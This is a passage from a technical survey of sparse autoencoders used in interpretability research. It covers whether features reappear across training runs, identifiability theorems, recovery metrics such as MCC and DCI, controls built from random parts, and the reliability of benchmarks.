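Paulo and Belrose (2026) used a stricter count in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the atoms and the encoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings made the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms, trained on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

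The cosines formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, so most of the unmatched atoms were not slightly rotated copies of their partners. The unmatched share fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched atoms had a clear meaning, so an atom that is easy to interpret may still not return. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it.

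Overlap fell as the researchers added atoms or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs that penalize the size of the coefficients agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss, and suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off makes it worse. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features that a model uses. Although these SAEs did not converge on one dictionary, the activations may still have a unique one that training failed to find.

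### Why another group found high agreement

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs can learn highly consistent features across training runs. It measures consistency by matching features one-to-one between runs and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. The two groups' Pythia experiments differed in several ways.

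| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Share of atoms that match in both encoder and decoder | Average cosine of matched atoms |
| Activations | Output of one feedforward layer | Residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs) |
| Number of atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Settings | Varied one at a time | Chosen from a sweep for the highest agreement |

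The scores explain part of the gap. If three quarters of the atoms return exactly and the rest have a cosine of 0.3 with their partners, the average is 0.83, even though a quarter of the dictionary has changed. But Song and colleagues' SAEs also seem to have been more consistent, since 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Smaller dictionaries and fewer active atoms both raise agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, and the winning setting on Pythia was 20 active atoms, the lowest value in the sweep. The difference in training length would tend to make Song and colleagues' SAEs less consistent.

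Song and colleagues themselves point out a risk in choosing settings by how well the retrained dictionaries agree. An SAE that is too sparse can return the same incomplete dictionary every time, so high agreement with poor reconstruction is a warning sign.

The groups also disagree about which SAE design is most consistent. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured consistency on DINOv2, an image model, and Gerasimov and colleagues measured it on GPT-2.

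| Study | Measure | ReLU with penalty | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues (Pythia-160M) | Average cosine | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Fel and colleagues (DINOv2) | Average cosine | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues (GPT-2) | Share of atoms that return in at least 95% of runs | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Dead atoms probably account for some of this reversal. Many atoms in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE almost never activated, so they were unlikely to match atoms in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives such atoms. Where ReLU SAEs did agree more, they also reconstructed the data less well, explaining 83% of the variance on GPT-2 against 89% for TopK at similar sparsity.

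Within a single dictionary, too, frequent atoms match more closely across training runs than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between atoms and their matches from another run was 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent.

Their simulations test whether runs that agree with each other have also found the true features. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and the right number of atoms, TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, and agreement between runs was about as high. With 160 atoms for 80 features, each run matched the true features at 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. Surplus atoms can therefore cause disagreement even when both dictionaries contain nearly all the true features. With 80 atoms for 800 features in 20 dimensions, runs matched the true features at 0.74 and each other at 0.62.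 The 0.74 is not far above chance, because a random direction in 20 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random features.

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If a TopK encoder recovers every k-sparse code exactly from the data point that code generates, the dictionary satisfies the spark condition, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem can apply. But a one-layer encoder cannot recover every code exactly when there are more atoms than dimensions and two or more atoms can be active at once, for the same reason that O'Neill and colleagues found an amortisation gap. The argument therefore does not explain the high agreement found in experiments on language models.

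### Atoms that almost never return

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each atom of a reference SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% of the atoms returned in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. With more training, the second group levelled off at about 8% of atoms after 10 billion tokens.

These unstable atoms matter less to the network's output. Removing them from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable atoms. The unstable atoms also activate less often and tend to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

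The unstable atoms of one run lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the stable atoms occupy, and that subspace fits the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as their own subspaces do. Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen with a simulation that has 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Atoms for the 80 returned in nearly every run, but atoms for the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition fails within the plane, so different runs can divide it differently. The subspace may then be identifiable even though its atoms are not, which is a form of block-wise identifiability. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the simulation doesn't prove that every unstable atom in a real SAE arises this way.

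An analyst may be able to predict without retraining which atoms will return. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines six statistics from a single run, one of which describes how crowded an atom's neighbourhood is. Given one stable and one unstable atom, the combination ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The paper also found that about 64% of atoms were stable when 64 were active per input, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active.

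### Making the runs agree

Fel and colleagues restrict where the atoms can lie. In an archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of points is impractical, so they summarize the data as 32,000 cluster centres and keep these fixed. A relaxed version lets each atom move a small distance from its average. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version, compared with 0.54 for TopK, with explained variance almost unchanged at 89%.

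Part of this gain may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres. If all the runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary, and changing the seed varies much less than it does for an ordinary SAE. Computing new centres for every run would make the test stricter. The atoms are also less distinct than TopK's, with a coherence (the similarity between the dictionary's most similar atoms) of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. When atoms are this similar, the codes can be uncertain even if the atoms are stable.

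Fel and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on agreement between training runs. They made collages of four objects, passed them through image models, and checked whether each kind of object had an atom that indicated its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.81 for TopK. With 20 kinds of object, an atom that never activates would score 0.80, so the TopK result is poor and the improvement is substantial.

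Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that returned most often, and briefly retrained the result. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This procedure selects for reproducibility, so it also keeps any error that every run makes.

### The same atoms with different codes

Agreement between atoms doesn't guarantee agreement between codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability for both at once. Take two k-sparse SAEs, trained independently on unlimited data, with dictionaries D and D′ and codes z and z′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if there is one matrix Π, which only reorders coordinates and flips signs, such that

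‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every input, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

The definition does not limit the tolerances ε_z and ε_D, so it means little unless they are small.

Their first theorem proves that a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. The proof constructs a dictionary with four atoms in one plane, such as

A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (0, 1), A₃ = (0.89, 0.45), A₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The point (1, 1) equals A₁ + A₂, but it also equals 0.75A₃ + 0.75A₄, up to rounding. If one encoder always used the first pair and another always used the second, their reconstructions would be identical and equally sparse. This dictionary violates the spark condition, so the theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not that every stable dictionary has it.

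### Approximate restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property would exclude such cases, but nobody can check it for every combination of 2k atoms. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data. For any two inputs, the atoms active in either one must satisfy the property with some constant δ below 1. They call this approximate restricted isometry.

The score is based on the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products among the selected atoms. These eigenvalues all equal 1 when the atoms are perpendicular, and the score is their average squared deviation from 1. For speed, it uses the 2k atoms that respond most strongly to a single input instead of comparing pairs of inputs. The score is therefore an average over selected cases, whereas the theorem needs a bound that holds in every case.

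The main theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy six assumptions:

1. Approximate restricted isometry holds.
2. For every atom, some two observed supports have only that atom in common, and any two atoms also occur in two supports that do not overlap.
3. The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, where ε is below a limit that depends on the other assumptions.
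4. Within each support, the coefficients vary freely enough to fill a region of k dimensions.
5. The data are bounded.
6. Each code has the best coefficients for its support, in the least-squares sense.

The differences between the two SAEs then shrink in proportion to ε. The proof matches subspaces first and then atoms, as Hillar and Sommer's does, but it allows approximate matches.

After the paper was accepted, the researchers translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean and found that their original fourth assumption was too weak, which the version above corrects. They also found that the proof doesn't need the sixth assumption or the second half of the second. The Lean proof does not cover the step that derives a varied enough set of codes from the fourth assumption, for which the paper gives a conventional proof.

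Trained SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. The second assumption excludes strict hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal". The third is even more demanding, since for inputs of length 1 and k = 40, the paper's formula requires an error below 0.007 on every input, however good the other constants are. The paper's SAEs on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore suggests what to improve, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these SAEs is identifiable.

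### A better encoder, with opposite results

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so coefficients can be negative. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on violations of approximate restricted isometry. iSAE-ME then replaces the one-layer encoder with one that corrects its code over five steps.

All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active per input. For each input, code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The researchers also replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which builds each code by adding one atom at a time. The first table gives results on synthetic data with either random or clustered true atoms.

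| True atoms | SAE | Squared error | Isometry deviation | Atom cosine | Code overlap | Code overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
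| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

With random atoms, code overlap rose from 0.11 for TopK to 0.997 for iSAE-ME, but the new encoder accounts for only part of the increase. The synthetic coefficients could be negative, so TopK needed two opposite atoms for every true one and had only half the atoms this required. Allowing negative coefficients made the dictionary nearly stable. The codes still disagreed because of the encoder, since OMP found much more consistent codes with the same atoms. The multi-step encoder removed that difference in consistency.

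The isometry penalty made almost no difference for random atoms and helped somewhat for clustered ones. The isometry score is also a poor guide to whether a dictionary is right. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, and TopK, whose dictionary was the least consistent in the table, scored 0.098.

On real activations, the multi-step encoder had the opposite effect on agreement.

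| Model | SAE | Squared error | Isometry deviation | Atom cosine | Code overlap | Code overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
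| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

In both models, iSAE-ME had the lowest error but the least consistent atoms and active sets. Its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs shared about 22 of the 40 active atoms for a typical input, compared with about 31 for AbsTopK. On Pythia-160M, however, the aligned codes from two iSAE-ME runs differed by 0.30 of their typical length, compared with 0.49 for TopK, so the atoms on which the iSAE-ME runs disagreed probably had small coefficients.

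Nelson and colleagues infer that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation. The lower error shows that the multi-step encoder can represent good codes, yet separate runs learn different dictionaries. A more flexible encoder may make this worse because it can work well with many dictionaries, so training is less constrained to a particular one.

The results are also consistent with there being no unique solution. The researchers chose 4,096 atoms and 40 active ones without knowing whether either number suits the activations, and they acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small. Comparing the final losses of individual runs would help explain why the dictionaries differ. If one run ends with a clearly higher loss than another, it stopped short of the optimum. If the losses are equal but the dictionaries differ, the objective may have several equally good solutions, or both runs may have stopped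 short of a better one.

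## Measuring recovery: scores, known factors and random controls

Comparing retrained models cannot reveal an error they all share. To find such errors, the analyst needs to compare the results with factors whose values are known or with a control that had little chance to learn those factors. Both comparisons produce scores, which can be high for reasons unrelated to recovery.

### Three scores

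Suppose the analyst knows the values of d true factors for a set of data points and has a learned code with m coordinates.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between factors and their matched coordinates, using the one-to-one matching that maximizes this average. A score of 1 means each matched coordinate is a rescaled copy of its factor, so MCC tests recovery up to reordering and rescaling. A rank-based version also gives 1 when each coordinate is an increasing or decreasing function of its factor.

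R² is the share of each factor's variance that a regression on the whole code explains, averaged over the factors. With linear regression, it tests only linear identifiability, so a code that mixes the factors can score as high as one that separates them.

DCI disentanglement also predicts each factor from the code, but it records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. If pᵢⱼ is the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to factor j, the coordinate's score is

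Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_d pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score averages these values, giving more weight to important coordinates. It falls when coordinates mix factors, but not when several coordinates share one factor. Two companion scores measure what it omits. Completeness is high when each factor depends on a single coordinate, and informativeness is high when the coordinates predict the factors accurately.

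### A mixed code with correlated factors

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on codes they constructed directly, so training could not affect the results. When the true factors were strongly correlated, a code that mixed them linearly reached an MCC of up to 0.97.

A case with two factors shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the code be

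ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂, ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂.

The covariance of ẑ₁ with z₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1.25 + ρ, so their correlation is (1 + 0.5ρ)/√(1.25 + ρ). The same holds for ẑ₂ and z₂. For DCI, the exact solution is z₁ = 1.33ẑ₁ − 0.67ẑ₂ and z₂ = 1.33ẑ₂ − 0.67ẑ₁. If importance is the size of the coefficient, each coordinate has two thirds of its importance for one factor and one third for the other.

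| Correlation between the factors | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 |

The code is equally mixed in every row, but MCC approaches 1 because z₂ increasingly resembles z₁. DCI instead understates recovery. The code contains both factors, and each coordinate clearly depends more on one than the other, but the DCI score is only 0.08, which suggests complete failure.

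The analyst can avoid both errors by regressing each coordinate on all the factors together. This gives coefficients of 1 and 0.5 at any correlation short of ±1, though they become harder to estimate as the correlation gets stronger. The analyst can also compute MCC on test data in which the factors vary independently. This matters for SAEs because an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low.

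### Lost factors, surplus coordinates and small samples

Joshi and colleagues also tested codes that had lost some of ten independent factors. With only one factor left, MCC is still 1 because it averages only over the matched pairs. DCI disentanglement can also be 1, because nothing in the code predicts the nine lost factors, so they have no importance and drop out of the average. R² falls to about 0.1, and MCC would too if the analyst divided by the number of factors instead of the number of pairs.

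The DCI result depends on the software. Some programs scale each factor's importances to add up to 1, even for factors that the code cannot predict. Those factors then keep their weight and lower the score. This may be why one of the paper's plots shows DCI declining as the code loses factors.

An SAE usually has far more coordinates than there are known factors, which causes further errors in the scores. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten. They also tested a code that did not mix any factors but split each one among ten coordinates, each active for one range of the factor's values. MCC fell to about 0.65 for this code, which has the same form as feature splitting in SAEs.

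Even random codes can have a high MCC, because the matching selects the largest of many chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues report that the score rises with the ratio of coordinates to data points, m/n. It was about 0.3 at a ratio of 0.1 and 0.83 at a ratio of 0.5, and they consider MCC unreliable when the ratio is above 0.1.

Their approximate formula for the chance score, √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n data points, suggests that the ratio of coordinates to data points is a poor guide at larger sizes. With 10 coordinates, the formula gives 0.21 for 100 data points and 0.48 for 20. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 data points, it gives only 0.05, although the ratio is 0.5, the same as for 10 coordinates and 20 data points. Chance correlations can be larger when both the atom and the factor are rarely active, so the safest baseline is a set of random codes with the same size,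 sparsity and number of data points.

### How many factors a circuit has

Counting the recovered factors requires knowing how many there are. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a current flowing through a resistor. Temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V can all be measured, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. Only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A code that contains just T and I has lost no information, and a code with all four quantities is also correct. The data cannot show which description is right, because that depends on what the analyst wants to explain.

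The scores handle such cases poorly. A linear regression predicts R perfectly from T, but it cannot multiply I by R, so the two-coordinate code scores lower for leaving out V. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, flexible predictors also missed dependencies of this kind. Even a perfect four-coordinate code can have a DCI below 1, because the coordinate for T also predicts R.

A list of labelled concepts for a language model also fixes one level of detail. If the list contains "dog" but the SAE has a separate atom for each breed, a low score may reflect the choice of labels.

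### Known concepts in language models

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that sets four concepts per sentence: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data. They trained several SAE designs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared them with supervised probes.

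The probes had a clearly higher MCC until the correlation between the two values reached about 0.9. TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between texts, did best among the unsupervised methods. All the SAEs had high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness. Most atoms seemed to respond to one concept, but each concept was spread over several atoms, and a classifier generally needed about ten atoms to reach its best accuracy. The high disentanglement is weaker evidence than it looks, since DCI can also be high for mixed codes with many surplus coordinates.

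The researchers then tested whether the atoms could control the concepts. For each concept value, they set the most correlated atom to five times its highest activation and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in log-odds. Selectivity is the effect on the target value divided by the total effect on the values of other concepts.

| SAE, with a training correlation of 0.1 | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
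|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Each target is compared with seven to nine values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average unrelated value changed about half as much as the target. Changing two atoms together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between atoms do not explain these side effects.

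Side effects don't prove that an atom is wrong, because the model may connect science with a certain sentiment in later layers, and an activation five times the usual maximum is an extreme intervention. The test covered only four concepts in simple sentences, but it shows that a high disentanglement score does not predict selective control, so any claim of such control needs a direct test.

### SAEs with random parts

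If an SAE with random atoms gets the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training found the right atoms. Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic experiment combined good reconstruction with poor recovery, built three such controls for real activations:

- a frozen decoder, whose atoms keep their random starting directions while the encoder learns;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions;
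- a frozen encoder, whose directions stay random while the atoms and activation thresholds learn.

They compared these controls with fully trained SAEs on three tests. For interpretability, one language model describes an atom and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing predicts a label, such as a person's profession, from the single best atom. Causal editing transfers atom values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it predicts is spoken there, and the score averages success on these two requirements.

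On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best control for each test scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single control matched the trained SAE on every test.

| BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
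| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The clearest warning comes from probing, where the researchers had 73,728 atoms to choose from and could usually find one that predicted the label, even when the atoms' directions were random. But the encoder paired with the frozen decoder was still trained, so its codes may track real features of the activations.

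The editing result is weaker than the headline claim, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 by failing the first requirement and meeting the second. One control on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is much better.

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but its atoms are not fully random because training can move them toward features. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to the starting direction to 0.95, which reduces this maximum to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. Partial learning of the features may therefore not fully explain the decoder's editing performance.

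Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs scored significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The controls show how much of a score an SAE can achieve without learning its atoms or its encoder directions. They cannot show that the trained atoms are wrong, because an insensitive test would give similar scores to a correct dictionary and a random one.

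### SAEs on random networks

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest.

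They also ran a version in which every occurrence of a word received a new random input vector, and interpretability fell almost to chance. In the ordinary random networks, a given word always has the same input vector, so an atom can respond to that word and be easy to describe.

A measure of how many different tokens activate an atom did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Atoms from random networks tended to activate on one or a few tokens at every depth, while atoms from trained networks activated on a wider range in later layers.

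This control tests whether a feature results from the network's training, not whether the SAE recovered a real factor. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums Dz, where z records the properties of the text. A random linear layer W turns them into WDz, which has the same sparse code z and the dictionary WD. An SAE that finds this dictionary has recovered real factors of the text, even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that high average interpretability does not demonstrate learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained networks.

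### How reliable the benchmarks are

Even a clear gap between an SAE and a control may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds to find the smallest difference that a comparison of two single runs could reliably detect. For the original sparse probing test with one atom, this was 0.035, slightly more than the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their best control. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three seeds, but the gap on that layer was still not statistically significant.

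Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC. One of the tests, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing the atoms for one class harms only that class's classifier. Another, spurious correlation removal, checks whether removing the atoms for a misleading concept makes a biased classifier less biased.

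| Test | Rank correlation with MCC, few atoms | Rank correlation with MCC, many atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1 or 16 atoms) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500 atoms) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500 atoms) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

On spurious correlation removal with 10 atoms, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On real activations, scores on both removal tests fell during training when the tests used 500 atoms. Chanin recommends against using either test.

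Sparse probing did better, but with 16 atoms its accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five, but it still separated similar SAEs poorly. The synthetic data could not validate interpretability scores or causal editing, because both need real language.

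### Chance matches among thousands of atoms

An analyst who searches thousands of atoms for one that tracks a label will find some matches by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the atoms' activations. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other atoms as the originals, but contain no additional information about the label.

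1. Fit one classifier to the original activations and the knockoffs together.
2. For each atom, subtract the size of its knockoff's coefficient from the size of its own, and call the difference W.
3. An atom that adds no information about the label is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one. The number of atoms with W below −t therefore estimates the number of false discoveries above t.
4. Choose the smallest t for which this estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of atoms selected.

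Enkhbayar applied the method to 512 atoms from a Pythia-70M SAE, using 4,096 film-review sentences with sentiment labels. The method selected 129 atoms at a threshold of 0.158. The 10% limit allowed at most 11 atoms to have a W of −0.158 or less.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the activations. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian model, which fits sparse, nonnegative codes poorly. The analysis also covered only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 atoms, so it could have missed rare features.

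Enkhbayar describes the unselected 75% of atoms as noise or spurious correlations, but they may represent concepts other than sentiment or duplicate the information in another atom. Selection also does not prove recovery, because an atom only needs to contain information about the label to pass this test. The mixed coordinate z₁ + 0.5z₂ from the earlier example could therefore pass for a label based on z₁.

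### A defensible combination

Since each measurement has different weaknesses, a claim of recovery needs several of them:

1. Train the SAE design on synthetic data with realistic sparsity, correlations and numbers of features. Report R² alongside MCC, and divide MCC by the number of true factors. A high R² with a low MCC suggests that the factors are present but mixed or split, while a low R² suggests that some are missing or that the code represents them nonlinearly.
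2. Compute these scores on test data in which the factors vary independently, and compare them with the scores of random codes of the same size and sparsity.
3. On real activations, label several concepts that vary independently. For each one, report how well the best atom detects it, how many atoms are needed to match a supervised probe, and how strongly the best atom responds to the other concepts.
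4. Repeat the tests with a frozen decoder and a frozen encoder, using several training seeds. Only a margin over these controls that clearly exceeds the variation between seeds is evidence for the learned atoms. If the claim is that the network learned the features, add a randomised network.
5. If the match came from a search over many atoms, confirm it on new data or control the false discoveries.

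Most atoms have no known label, so the evidence about them is indirect. Concepts that researchers can label are also likely to be common, and SAEs recover common features more reliably than rare ones. Good results on labelled concepts may therefore overstate how much of the rest of the dictionary is correct.

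## What theorems say a trained network encodes

Even a perfect SAE recovers only the factors behind a network's activations. These tell us about the world only if the activations contain the world's factors in a form that a sparse linear model can separate. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue in three steps that they do:

1. A network trained to classify its inputs represents the factors behind them up to a linear map.
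2. If few factors are active at a time, sparse coding can recover them individually, even when they outnumber the neurons.
3. Because nobody knows the true factors, researchers judge the result by measures of interpretability.

This is the same two-stage pattern, but classification supplies the linear stage, which a theorem about LeJEPA supplied for DSReg. The claim is surprising because the process g that turns the factors z into an input x and the network f that turns x into activations are both nonlinear, yet the argument requires the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) to be linear.

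Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. In a vision transformer, adding the activations for the elephant and the ball gives roughly the activations for the picture of both. Ten further examples showed a significant effect in the activations but not in the pixels. This is evidence that pairs of objects combine additively. A linear map would require much more, so the first step depends on theorems.

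### Networks that make the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models whose output probabilities have the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(w_y · f(x)),

where f(x) is the last layer's activation vector and w_y is a weight vector for label y. Most image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens. Suppose two such models, each with M last-layer neurons, give the same probabilities for every input.

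1. In the log ratio of two labels' probabilities, the normalising constant cancels. This leaves (w_a − w_b) · f(x), which must equal (w′_a − w′_b) · f′(x) in the other model.
2. Take M pairs of labels whose weight differences are linearly independent in both models. They give M equations, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where L and L′ are invertible matrices.
3. Solving for f(x) gives f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix is the same for every input, so the two representations differ by a linear map.

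The second step requires at least M + 1 labels. A classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons does not have enough, but a language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 neurons does.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) generalises this result to models of different widths whose weights need not use every dimension. If two such models make the same predictions, the parts of their activations that affect the probabilities must be related by a linear map. These parts have the same number of dimensions, called the effective complexity. The rest of the activations can contain anything.

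They also show which linear patterns such models must share. For example, a model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" might be a linear function of its activations for the text alone. If this pattern lies within the part of the activations that affects the predicted probabilities, either all models with the same predictions have it or none do. Finding it in one model therefore reveals something about the distribution of text, not just about that model.

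*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general rule for such claims. One can split a predictor into a representation and a final stage in many ways, and the set of permitted splits is called a fibre. The predictions determine a property of the representation only if every split in the fibre has that property. Suppose we append a photograph's background to the representation and let the final stage ignore it. The predictions stay the same, but a probe can now detect the background. To determine more about the representation, an analyst must restrict the permitted splits, as Roeder and colleagues do by requiring a linear output layer and enough varied labels.

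### From another network to the world

These results compare networks with one another, so they establish statistical identifiability. They also establish structural identifiability if the true label probabilities have the form p(y | x) ∝ exp(v_y · z), where z contains the true factors. The true factors then replace f′(x) in the proof, so the last layer must be a linear function of them.

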